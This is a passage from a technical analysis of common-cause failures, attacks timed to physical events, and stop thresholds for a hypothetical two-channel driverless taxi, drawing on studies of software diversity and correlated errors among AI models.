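In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages gave little protection. There were 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failures, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

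Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting therefore protected mainly against an unusually bad program, and much less against the mistake that many programs shared. The experiment covered a single task, so the proportions could be quite different for another.

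Pairing a human-written program with a machine-written one has given better results than pairing two of the same kind. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that people wrote before AI coding tools became common with programs from 14 language models. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed. On one of the three problems, in pools where the average program failed on 1 test case in 100,000, two human-written programs failed together 212 times less often than a single program failed. The reduction was 119 times for two machine-written programs and 407 times for one of each. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been 100,000 times.

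In some pools, the mixed pairs failed together less often than independence would predict, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows. Almeida and colleagues advise caution about the most extreme gains, because a single leftover fault can dominate a small pool. The more reliable pools also consisted largely of programs with no detected faults, so a faulty program was often paired with a flawless one, whereas a developer of driverless taxis cannot expect to find a flawless perception system.

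### Whether separately trained models make the same mistakes

The taxi's driving system relies on learned perception, for which there is less direct evidence. Most recent measurements concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the correlation is substantially higher for more accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture. Buying a more accurate model from another company may therefore reduce one source of correlation while increasing another.

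In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. Unlike in the 2025 results, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Possible explanations for the correlation include similar training text and features of the questions. Mistakes in the answer key account for little of it.

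These correlations describe how far numerical answers miss in the same direction. They are not values of β, which describes how often two channels both fail outright, a much rarer event. But they do show that separate companies and separate training runs are poor evidence of independence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that the correlation can differ between good and bad cases. The taxi's developer should likewise measure the correlation for missed obstacles separately from that for false ones, since a low correlation for one is little evidence of a low correlation for the other.

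In work closer to driving, *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to networks that classify degraded images. According to the paper, the model predicts negatively correlated failures whenever different inputs are difficult for the two methods. This is too optimistic, because the covariance can be negative but does not have to be. For example, two networks may differ in how they rank images by difficulty and still both perform poorly in fog.

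Retraining can also change the correlation between failures. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), further training raised the accuracy of a network that detects cyberattacks from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test items, the network got 784 wrong that it had got right before. If a retrained camera network began to fail in a few cases where the lidar also fails, joint failures would rise even if the camera network's average accuracy improved.

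### Estimating β

Developers can estimate β from past failures, from a checklist or by testing both channels on the same demands.

Nuclear plants have the best records of joint failures. Ma and Kvarfordt report that in pairs of similar components, about 2% of failure events involve both, down from 4% in an earlier period. This share of events has to be converted to β, the share of a component's failures that are joint. In 100 events, two of them joint, each component fails 49 times by itself and twice with the other, so β is 2/51, or about 0.04.

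The share of events that are joint varies widely by component. For pairs of water-intake screens that debris or similar conditions can block, the share is 15%. For electric pumps that fail to start, the estimate is 1.1%, with a 90% range from 0.2% to 2.6%. The pump estimate uses 15 years of records from the whole US industry, which contain only four common-cause events of this type.

Where records are missing, engineers often use a checklist to estimate β. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes one by Humphreys, in which engineers score a design from A (worst) to E (best) in eight categories and add up the points. The resulting β ranges from 0.001 for the best possible score to 0.3 for the worst. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software and emphasises software-specific attributes. A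 checklist makes engineers' judgement consistent and open to challenge, but a reviewer should not accept the score as a measurement, because it is still a judgement.

Testing is the best way to estimate β for the taxi. The developer can collect demands on which the driving system has failed and replay them to the monitor, with realistic lidar data for each. If the monitor fails on 5 out of 100, the estimate of β is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.11. If it fails on none, β could still be as high as 0.03, which would make the probability of joint failure 30 times the figure in the safety case. The 100 failures have to be typical of those on the road, since a collection from sunny test tracks would leave out failures in fog.

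### Why hardware figures do not carry over

A developer with no test results might be tempted to borrow the nuclear figure of 0.04. There are several reasons not to.

Pumps wear out at different times, but a software fault causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. So if both computers run the same program on the same data, β for a design fault is 1. If they run different programs, β could be any value below 1.

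The nuclear database also excludes failures caused by equipment outside the component, such as the loss of its power supply. For the taxi, that would leave out failures of the main battery, the update server and the mobile network, which the dependency search identified as shared. The analyst has to add each of these failures as a separate shock.

Nuclear engineers could pool 15 years of data because pumps changed little between 2006 and 2020. But a perception network may change several times a year, and its failures depend on local weather and traffic.

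### Reporting a range

*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes that engineers usually know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often it fails together with others. A single value of β does not show this difference in knowledge. A robust Bayesian analysis starts from a range of opinions and shows how much the data narrow that range.

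Suppose one expert expects a β of 0.01 and another expects 0.3, and each gives that opinion the same weight as ten observed failures. If the monitor then handles all of the driving system's first ten failures, the experts' estimates fall to 0.005 and 0.15, still a factor of 30 apart. After 100 failures, five of them shared by the monitor, the estimates are 0.046 and 0.073. The safety case could report that range and explain that the remaining disagreement has little effect on the result.

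This table shows what different values of β mean for the taxi if each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is one demand every 100 hours.

| β | Where such a value might come from | Joint failures per demand | Joint failures per hour | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete independence | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 0.02 | Nuclear pumps that fail to start | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 21 |
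| 0.05 | The taxi's baseline | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 51 |
| 0.1 | The fog example | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 101 |
| 0.3 | Worst checklist score | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 |

The developer should base the claim on the upper end of the range, and state which software versions and mix of demands the claim covers. It can also work backwards from an acceptable rate of joint failure. If the company and its regulator could accept a joint failure on 1 demand in 10,000, β has to stay below about 0.1. Replaying 100 failures and finding that no more than four are shared would support that at 95% confidence. The table covers accidents, not attacks.

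## Calculating the effect of attacks timed to physical events

With a β of 0.05, the taxi's two channels fail together on a demand 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. That calculation treats demands as random. An attacker can wait for a demand or cause one, so whether an attack coincides with a demand is mostly not a matter of chance.

### What timing adds

Suppose that attacks capable of disabling both channels succeed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour of driving. The figure is invented. Suppose also that the company notices within 10 hours that the channels have stopped working and that, as before, a demand arrives once per 100 hours on average. If the attacker disables the channels at a random moment, the chance of a demand before anybody notices is

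1 − e^(−10/100) ≈ 0.095

Multiplying this by the attack rate gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour, about a fifth of the accidental rate. From this figure alone, a developer might conclude that attacks add little to the risk.

Timing an attack to the weather can make a demand more likely while the channels are disabled. If demands are ten times as frequent in heavy rain and an attacker disables the channels at the start of a ten-hour downpour, the probability of a demand during the downpour is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. An attacker who puts an obstacle in the taxi's path, or who keeps hidden access to both channels and disables them when a demand comes, depends very little on chance.

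| When the channels stop working | Chance of meeting a demand | Harmful events per hour | Compared with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a random moment | 9.5% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 times |
| At the start of a ten-hour downpour | 63% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 times |
| When a demand arrives | Almost 100% | Almost 10⁻⁶ | 2 times |

The attack rate is the same in every row, so the tenfold difference between the top and bottom rows comes entirely from timing. It would still be tenfold if the attack rate were a thousand times lower.

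Faster detection widens the gap between random and timed attacks. If the company noticed disabled channels within one hour, the random attack would coincide with a demand only 1% of the time, but an attack timed to the demand would do as much harm as before. A safety case can therefore take credit for quick detection only against attacks that are not timed to a demand.

Hidden access is different because the taxi behaves normally until the attacker uses it, so the company has to find the intruder instead of the fault. If access survives for an average of L hours before somebody finds it, and both discovery and demands arrive at random, the demand comes first with probability

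L / (L + 100)

If an intruder's access lasts for 1,000 hours of driving, or 100 days at ten hours a day, this probability is 91%. The company would have to find intruders within ten days on average to reduce it to 50%, and within one day to reduce it to 9%.

### Sabotage that waits by itself

Some attacks need no timing because they cause harm only when the vehicle needs the damaged part. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) distinguish two ways to cause an accident in a system with several channels. An attacker can make a majority of channels agree on a dangerous action at a chosen time, or can remove the system's redundancy without this being apparent, by leaving one or more channels unable to respond when another fails by accident.

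An attacker who could never defeat both of the taxi's channels may easily be able to carry out the second kind of attack. Suppose that attacks on the monitor alone succeed at 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times as often as attacks on both channels, and that nobody tests the monitor for 1,000 hours after each success. During that time the taxi misses an obstacle whenever the driving system does, which is on 1 demand in 1,000, or 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The chance of a miss before the next test is about 1%, so these attacks cause 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour, roughly as many as the random attack on both channels.

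Testing the monitor at the start of every ten-hour shift would cut this to about 10⁻⁹. The test has to make the monitor respond to an obstacle, because an attacker who can alter the monitor can probably alter its status report too.

Gashi and colleagues left this kind of sabotage out of their calculations because they expected ordinary checks on message values to expose a corrupted channel quickly. That is reasonable for the system they studied, in which three channels constantly report the position of a motor, but less so for an emergency function that may do nothing visible for weeks.

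Popov (2015), in *Stochastic Modeling of Safety and Security of the e-Motor, an ASIL-D Device*, modelled a vehicle component with this weakness. The device controls an electric motor through two different software channels, each of which stores a "safe state" to adopt after a fault. If an attacker alters the stored state, the change does no harm until the device develops a fault and adopts that state, which is now dangerous. The project's initial safety analysis had missed this attack. In the taxi, the equivalent would be a change to the emergency-stop routine, which could go unnoticed for months until the taxi needed to make an emergency stop.

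### Whether an attacker would wait

Waiting has a cost, because the company may close the way in before the attacker uses it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this trade-off into a small model. They define persistence (P) as the chance that an unused means of attack still works in the next period, and stealth (S) as the chance that it still works after the attacker has used it. The attacker acts only when the stakes reach a threshold. If the stakes reach it with probability p in each period, the average gain from acting is G, and a gain one period later is worth a fraction w of a gain now, the value of holding the means of attack is

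V = pG / ((1 − wP) + pw(P − S))

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. In one example, the stakes in each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, w is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. The attacker should strike at once, whatever the stakes, if persistence is 0.1, but wait for stakes of at least 3 if it is 0.9. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and persistence is still 0.9, the attacker should wait for 16 or 32.

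Road traffic probably resembles the second set of stakes, since most hours of driving offer an attacker very little and a few offer a great deal. The model also implies that fast patching gives an attacker less reason to wait. An attacker who expects to lose access within a week is more likely to use it on an ordinary afternoon, when a demand is unlikely.

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four past cases, including Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. They judged that Stuxnet had low persistence and good stealth, and therefore suited immediate use. They chose these inputs after the event, so the result is weak confirmation of the model. Paulson and Griffin offer a rival model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* because several of the inputs are hard to measure. Neither model can predict when somebody will attack a taxi, but together they make it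 hard to defend a safety case that assumes attackers strike at random.

### One weakness across a fleet

The attacks considered so far each affect one taxi. In a fleet of 800, each driving ten hours a day, timed attacks at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per taxi per hour of driving would harm one taxi about every four months. If the 10⁻⁶ per hour instead described a weakness in the update server, which all 800 taxis share, an attack would succeed about once in 270 years of service and disable the whole fleet.

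Each taxi's hourly risk of being disabled is the same in both cases, so a claim about an individual vehicle would apply equally to both. But if the company took ten hours to notice the shared attack, about 76 taxis would fail to brake when they needed to.

Timing matters less to an attacker who can reach the whole fleet. With 800 taxis on the road, one of them meets a demand every seven and a half minutes on average. Even an attack at a random moment is almost certain to hurt somebody, and the harm depends mainly on how quickly the company can stop the fleet. If that took half an hour, the taxis would meet about four demands.

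The once-in-270-years figure also understates the risk. It is based on the same attack rate whether an attack would affect one taxi or 800, and an attacker would presumably try harder if it would affect 800.

The company could divide the fleet into four groups with different software, so that a single flaw would affect only 200 taxis. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019) predicts that an attacker's effort will grow with the number of software packages the attacker has to infect, though not proportionally. But the company would have four sets of flaws to guard against, and if each software version were as weak as the original, attacks would come four times as often. The average harm would then stay the same, but the worst event would be a quarter of the size.

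The benefit of running different driving programs depends on whether their libraries and operating systems also differ. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) models an attacker who can take over an application through a flaw in a library it calls or in the operating system it runs on. One attack could therefore still compromise four different driving programs that share an operating system.

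### Synchronised attacks and failure regions

An attack can make a channel less reliable without disabling it completely. Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, treats a successful attack as adding "failure regions" to a program, which are sets of inputs on which the program gives the wrong answer. All software may already have some by accident. In the accompanying software, Popov's *A SAN Model of effect of cyber-attacks on reliability*, each further successful attack adds more failure regions, so repeated attacks make a program steadily less reliable while it still handles most inputs correctly.

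The 2017 model has two channels, either of which is enough to keep the system safe. When attackers synchronised their attacks on the channels, the system could be more than ten times less reliable than when they attacked each one independently. Popov did not find this surprising, and concluded that an assessment of any security measure depends heavily on the attacker it assumes.

Invented figures for the taxi show one way such a gap can arise. Suppose an attack makes a channel blind to 5% of demands. If two unrelated attacks each hit a different channel, the blind spots overlap by chance on 0.25% of demands. If one attacker gives both channels the same blind spot, such as pedestrians after dark, both fail on the full 5%, which is 20 times as many. That attacker can also compromise both channels at the same time, whereas unrelated attacks would coincide only by chance.

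Two kinds of maintenance counteract this. Patching corrects the flaw that let the attacker in. Periodic restoration, also called cleansing or proactive recovery, replaces the software with a clean copy on a schedule, even if nobody suspects an attack. Restoration removes the failure regions that the attack added but leaves the original flaw, so the attacker can return.

*Quantitative Evaluation of the Efficacy of Defence-in-Depth in Critical Infrastructures* (Netkachov, Popov and Salako, 2019) measured the effect of restoration using a special case of the 2017 model. It simulated a power network with 32 substations over ten years, 300 times for each setting, with weekly attacks. The attacks targeted the devices that disconnect overloaded equipment, and a compromised channel failed 1,000 times as often as a healthy one. Without attacks, the network delivered 98.45% of its maximum power. The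 table shows how many more percentage points it lost under attack.

| Restoration | One channel | Two channels, independent attacks | Two channels, synchronised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.3 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| Yearly | 6.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Monthly | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

With yearly restoration, the second channel cut losses 14-fold against independent attacks but only about twofold against synchronised ones. An independent attacker has to hit the same device twice, and restoration often comes between the two attacks, whereas a synchronised attacker succeeds in one visit. With monthly restoration, losses from independent attacks are so small that they can barely be distinguished in the simulation from losses with no attacks.

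The second channel made no measurable difference when there was no attack, because healthy devices failed only about once in ten years. A developer who considered only accidents would have seen no reason to pay for it.

Monthly restoration would do much less for the taxi, which drives about 300 hours a month and meets three demands on average in that time. If an attack came at a random point in the month, the taxi would have a 68% chance of meeting a demand before the next restoration. Restoring the software after every ten-hour shift would reduce this to 5%. However, *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) notes that a reset may interrupt all normal service, and the taxi would earn no income while its software was being restored.

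Netkachov and colleagues also assumed that restoration always works and cleans every device at once. If the taxi's clean copies come from the shared update server, an attacker who controls the server could corrupt both channels again during restoration.

### A simulated car under constant attack

The model in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) is the closest to the taxi's design, with a learned perception system and a separate safety monitor. The modelled car meets about 197 road hazards an hour and overlooks 5% of them at first. Most hazards pass in around four seconds without harm. An accident can happen whether the car sees the hazard promptly, late or not at all, but the probability differs in each case.

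They considered five ways in which a successful attack might weaken the car. Two affect perception, making the car overlook hazards ten times as often or take 1,000 times as long to notice a hazard it has overlooked. The other three make the monitor fail ten times as often, each on a different kind of hazard: those the car has seen promptly, overlooked or seen late. They then calculated the probability of an accident with each weakness alone and with all five together.

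A tenfold rise in the monitor's failure rate for promptly seen hazards gave a 14% probability of an accident after 100 hours. The other four weaknesses individually appeared to make almost no difference, but all five together gave a probability of more than 90%. Kosari and colleagues explain that a single weakness leaves other barriers in place, whereas the combined attack removes them together. Adding up the separate effects therefore cannot predict the joint effect.

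These percentages are a poor guide to how often attacks will cause accidents. In the model, attacks arrive at 0.1 per hour and half succeed, so the chance that an attacker compromises the car within 100 hours is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%. The compromise lasts 10,000 hours on average. Kosari and colleagues state that the attack rate and success probability are not based on empirical data. The results are best read as the chance of an accident for a car that an attacker has almost certainly compromised already. If compromises happened at the taxi's illustrative rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, attacks could cause an accident in at most 1 in 10,000 periods of 100 hours, even if every compromise ended in a crash.

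The paper's comparison with an unattacked car also uses figures that don't match the rates it lists. It gives the probability of an accident without attacks as 0.4% after 100 hours, rising by only 0.04 percentage points over the next 1,000 hours. But the listed hazard and accident rates imply about 2% in the first 100 hours and a steady rise after that.

The multipliers that represent the five weaknesses probably explain this. Kosari and colleagues say they began with all of them at 0. A multiplier of 0, unlike the neutral value of 1, would reduce an accident rate to zero as soon as an attack succeeded. The car would then be at risk only until the first successful attack, after about 20 hours, and almost immune to accidents afterwards. This closely reproduces both published figures.

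If this is right, the fair comparison for the weakened monitor is between 2% and 14%, which is still a large effect. The ranking of the other four weaknesses would be unreliable, because the model would have tested each of them in a car that could hardly crash. A developer should rerun the model with the multipliers at 1 before deciding that longer blindness, for example, is harmless.

The principle behind the finding about combined weaknesses is more robust than the 90% figure. In any model, if two barriers in a row each let through ten times as much, together they let through a hundred times as much. But the 90% figure also assumes that blindness lasts about an hour on average instead of 3.6 seconds, and few road hazards last that long.

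### When another channel helps the attacker

Adding a channel protects against accidents but also gives an attacker one more thing to attack. Gashi and colleagues calculated this trade-off for their motor, which has three channels and acts on any command that two of them agree on. Encryption protects the messages on each channel. An attacker has to break two channels to forge a command, but only one to read the messages.

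Suppose first that the attacker searches for the encryption keys by trial. An attacker who can try a fraction τ of all possible keys finds a given key with probability τ. If the channels use different keys, the probability of finding two with the same total effort is about τ²/2. The designer can therefore hold the chance of a forged command to 1 in 1,000,000 if the search has at most a 0.0014 probability of finding a given key.

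Multiplying is justified here because the designer drew the keys at random, so finding one doesn't help in finding the next. The similar multiplication in the taxi's safety case lacks this justification, because nobody chose the taxi's cameras and lidar at random from all possible sensors.

Using two different keys instead of one greatly improves protection that is already strong but barely improves weak protection. To reach a 2% chance of success, an attacker needs about ten times as much effort against two different keys as against one, while certain success takes only twice the effort.

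The balance changes if the encryption product may contain a hidden flaw that the attacker knows. Suppose five products are on the market and one has such a flaw. If the designer uses the same product in all three channels, there is a 20% chance that the attacker can both read the messages and forge commands. If the designer uses three different products, the attacker cannot forge commands, because at most one channel has the flaw, but the chance that the attacker can read the messages rises to 60%.

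If three of seven products have flaws, using three different ones reduces the chance of forged commands only from 43% to 37%, while the chance of a leak rises from 43% to 89%. By Gashi and colleagues' measure, diversity is worthwhile in this case only if a forged command would do more than eight times as much harm as a leak. It probably would in a vehicle, though a leak can help someone plan a better attack. If more than half the products have flaws, diversity increases both risks.

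The taxi's second channel adds a different kind of risk, because every extra device that can apply the brakes by itself is another way to cause a needless stop.

### Whether attacks have probabilities at all

The calculations above use an invented attack rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Many security specialists would object to any such number. An accident rate makes sense because the same kind of part fails repeatedly under similar conditions, but an attack is a deliberate and often single act by someone who may change plans after reading the safety case. On this view, any result calculated from an attack rate is still a guess, even if it looks like a measurement.

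Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the objection confuses how an attack works with what the system's owner can know. Even if the attacker has a precise plan, the owner does not know when the next successful attack will come and can use probability to reason about that uncertainty. For events that happen once, they interpret probability as strength of belief. They also consider mistaken a similar argument that engineers once made against assigning probabilities to software failures, which was that a bug causes a failure every time the same conditions recur.

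They concede that statistical extrapolation is "close to impossible" for a one-off attack by a hostile government, though vandalism by large crowds leaves enough data for it. They also observe that discovering a security hole changes the attack process, because intruders may then exploit the hole intensively until somebody repairs it. An attack rate estimated before the discovery would be useless afterward.

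Popov is more pessimistic in the 2015 study of the motor. He divides a model's inputs into knowable ones, such as how often parts fail and how long repairs take, and unknowable ones, which include nearly everything about the attacker. He does not believe that anyone will predict attacks the way engineers predict software failures. He proposes sensitivity analysis instead, running the model over a range of plausible values to see where the risk becomes unacceptable. In his published results, however, he varies only the repair rates and leaves the attack rates for later work.

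A developer can answer the objection without settling the philosophical question, for example by making claims conditional on the attack. The developer can claim that "if both channels stop working and nobody notices for ten hours, the chance that a demand occurs in that time is 9.5%" without estimating an attack rate. The probability depends on the detection time and the frequency of demands, both of which the developer can measure. Kosari and colleagues' results are useful only as conditional claims of this kind.

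The developer can also use a bound, by calculating how frequent attacks would have to be before they mattered and asking whether anybody can rule out that frequency. Timed attacks on the taxi would equal the accidental risk at 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one successful attack every eight months across the 800-taxi fleet. Random attacks would have to be ten times as frequent. A security team can use what it knows of its own defences to judge whether one successful attack every eight months is plausible, even if it would refuse to estimate the rate.

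Operating experience can also bound the rate of successful attacks, but the bound is much weaker than it appears. If attacks on different taxis were independent, a year with no successful attacks in the fleet's 2.9 million driving hours would put the rate below about 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence. If the taxis share a weakness, the year counts as only 3,650 hours of one fleet's service, and the bound rises to about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Neither bound accounts for undetected intruders or applies to next year's attackers.

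Netkachov and colleagues also favour bounds, arguing that even a correct estimate of today's threat would soon be out of date. They suggest that a general model, in which an attack makes a device fail more often, could represent attacks nobody has yet seen. They tested the general model against a detailed model of one attack that secretly lowered the load at which devices would disconnect equipment. With weekly attacks and monthly inspections, the network delivered 96.9% of its maximum power in the detailed model and 97.7% in the general one.

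The paper describes the agreement between the detailed and general models as striking, but it holds for only one inspection schedule. With yearly inspections, 77% was delivered in the detailed model and 92% in the general one. With no inspections, the figures were 22% and 79%. The severity of the general attack was also chosen after a milder setting had almost no effect. A general model can help set bounds by showing how losses change as attacks become more severe, but one well-chosen setting does not represent attacks that nobody has seen.

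An attack can be measured by the effort it requires instead of by time. Gashi and colleagues count the keys an attacker has to try, which the designer can calculate without knowing who will attack or when. Their method works because trying keys is a uniform task with a known number of steps. Nobody has a comparable unit for finding a flaw in an update server, and the effort may fall sharply when somebody publishes the flaw or sells a tool that exploits it.

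The remaining option is to assume that the attack succeeds and examine the worst result. Kosari and colleagues recommend including several weaknesses at once in such an analysis, since an attacker has no reason to stop at one. For the taxi, the worst case is two disabled channels and a missed obstacle every 100 hours. The company can use this analysis to compare designs, but not to decide whether to spend more on protection against fog or against hackers, because it leaves out how likely either is. A taxi that stops within a minute of losing both channels, and travels slowly enough that most collisions would be minor, does better in the worst case whatever the attack rate.

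Conditional claims deserve the most weight, because the developer can test their inputs and they do not depend on the attacker's intentions. However, they do not include an attack rate. A stated range can be used for planning, but that range rests on judgement, while the accident figures rest on test results. Adding the two into a single number would hide which part a reviewer ought to question.

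## Setting thresholds for stopping, degrading and calling for help

A taxi that has lost both braking channels should stop as soon as it can. Usually, though, the only evidence of a failure comes from alarms, some of which are false. A needless stop can also hurt people, so the developer has to choose a response threshold that accounts for both needless stops and failures to stop when necessary.

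### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. C_miss is the harm from carrying on when the danger is real, and C_stop is the harm from stopping when it is not. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop. The taxi should therefore stop when

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a needless stop, for the delay and the chance of a rear-end collision, and a loss of 1,000 to a missed danger. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001. At that threshold, only about one stop in 1,000 is necessary.

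The formula assumes that stopping prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a tenth, the 1,000 in the formula becomes 100 and the threshold rises to about 0.01. Developers can also underestimate C_stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes an earlier simulation of a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line, with another vehicle behind it. The researchers tried different braking forces and reaction times and concluded that braking this way could be unsafe.

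### When the whole fleet stops

Suppose a false alarm stops all 800 taxis at once. Each stop does more harm than it would alone, because the taxis block each other and emergency vehicles, and all need help from the same staff. In the earlier queueing example, staff answered a request in 30 seconds on an ordinary day, but a request waited 23 minutes after an hour of blackout. If the harm from a stop grows in proportion to its length, a harm of 50 per vehicle is plausible. The threshold then rises to 50/1,050, or about 0.048.

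Combined failures can also increase the harm from continuing to operate. A taxi whose monitor has failed has no backup if its main system fails to brake, and a blackout may delay the ambulance. If this raises C_miss to 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.0001.

| Situation | C_stop | C_miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One taxi, ordinary day | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| The whole fleet would stop | 50 | 1,000 | 0.048 |
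| Combined failures make a miss worse | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Both | 50 | 10,000 | 0.005 |

Joint failure can justify either more caution or less, depending on whether it adds more to the harm from missed interventions or to the harm from unnecessary ones. A developer who lowers every threshold as a precaution may increase the risk of a fleet-wide stop.

The incidents collected in *When Stopping Fails* show that stopping an autonomous vehicle can cause harm. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and could not clear the road. In 2024, several robotaxis in Austin pulled over during severe weather, as their safety response required, but partly blocked traffic. Because they come from news reports and public records, these incidents don't establish how often stopping causes harm.

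Some newer tools treat obstruction as a hazard in itself. *CoSafe* (2026), a system that monitors automated vehicles in mixed traffic, checks for stalling and deadlock as well as collisions and missed stop signals. A vehicle is stalling if it stays below a creeping speed for a set period without a valid reason to stop. In a deadlock, vehicles wait for each other, so the system has to look at several vehicles together to detect it. *STCLocker* (2025) describes a testing tool that searches for traffic scenarios that produce deadlocks. A developer could use such tests to estimate C_stop for a fleet instead of guessing it.

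A single taxi cannot account for the consequences to the fleet. If the probability of danger were 0.004, each taxi would stop under its own rule, while all 800 would carry on under the fleet rule. The company therefore needs a separate threshold for suspending the service, and someone with the authority to apply it.

Waymo's decision during the San Francisco blackout shows how hard this can be. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company kept its service running at first so that passengers could reach their destinations. It suspended the service after the power company's repair estimates proved too optimistic. A count of waiting taxis would be a better trigger because it doesn't depend on a forecast. In the queueing example, 50 taxis would be waiting within two minutes.

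### When two alarms have one cause

The threshold is useful only if the taxi can estimate p. Suppose the chance of an attack at any given moment is 10⁻⁵, and any attack is dangerous. The taxi has two alarms. One sounds when its link to the company behaves abnormally, and the other when traffic signals do not match the taxi's predictions. Each sounds with probability 0.2 during an attack and 0.01 otherwise.

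Each alarm is 20 times as likely to sound during an attack as at other times. If the alarms are independent, two sounding together multiply the odds of an attack by 20 × 20 = 400, from 0.00001 to 0.004. At such small values, odds and probabilities are almost the same.

But phone masts and traffic signals share a power grid. Suppose that a harmless power cut makes both alarms sound together with probability 0.005. Each alarm's overall false-alarm rate is still 0.01, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. During an attack, both sound with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is only eight times as high. When both sound, the odds of an attack are then just 0.00008.

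The alarms may also be correlated during an attack. If an attack always triggers both alarms or neither, the probability that both sound is 0.2, which is 40 times 0.005, and the odds are 0.0004.

| How the alarms behave | Odds after both sound | Threshold 0.0001 | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.004 | Stop | Stop | Carry on |
| A power cut can trigger both | 0.00008 | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
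| A power cut can trigger both, and an attack triggers both or neither | 0.0004 | Stop | Carry on | Carry on |

Counting alarms can even rank the evidence for an attack in the wrong order. In the second row, one alarm alone is stronger evidence of an attack than both together, because a power cut would have set off both. That one alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 32 (0.16 divided by 0.005).

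A developer can estimate how often the alarms sound together from the fleet's records, but only if the records include power cuts. In a year without a power cut, each alarm would sound falsely with probability 0.005, and both together with probability of about 0.000025. The taxis' estimate of the odds of an attack would then be 200 times too high in the next blackout.

The taxi benefits from a separate way to detect power cuts. If it has confirmed that the power is on, two alarms raise the odds of an attack to about 0.016. During a confirmed power cut, the alarms don't change the odds, because they would sound with or without an attack.

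The taxi still cannot ignore a possible attack during a power cut, because an attacker may have waited for one. If attacks are 20 times as likely during power cuts, the odds are 0.0002 regardless of the alarms, which is above the lowest threshold in the table. The starting probability would also be higher in an armed conflict, so the same alarms might justify a stop.

### How an attacker could exploit a fixed threshold

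An attacker who knows roughly where the thresholds are can try to stay below each one. Frempong-Kore and colleagues examined this for the dam gate described earlier using a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), which involves taking one quantity at a time, such as water level, and working out what would happen if it departed from its intended value. They found 18 such deviations across five quantities. After adding an attacker to the analysis, they concluded that the attacker could combine several deviations to cause harm that conventional safeguards would not detect. They did the analysis on paper, so it does not show how easy this would be at a working dam.

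An attacker can also flood the operators with requests. Each request may be minor and plausible, but together they delay the one that matters. The San Francisco blackout had this effect without an attacker. Kröger and Brettin write that people are likely to make more mistakes when heavy work suddenly follows a quiet period, so a flood could make the operators' answers worse as well as slower.

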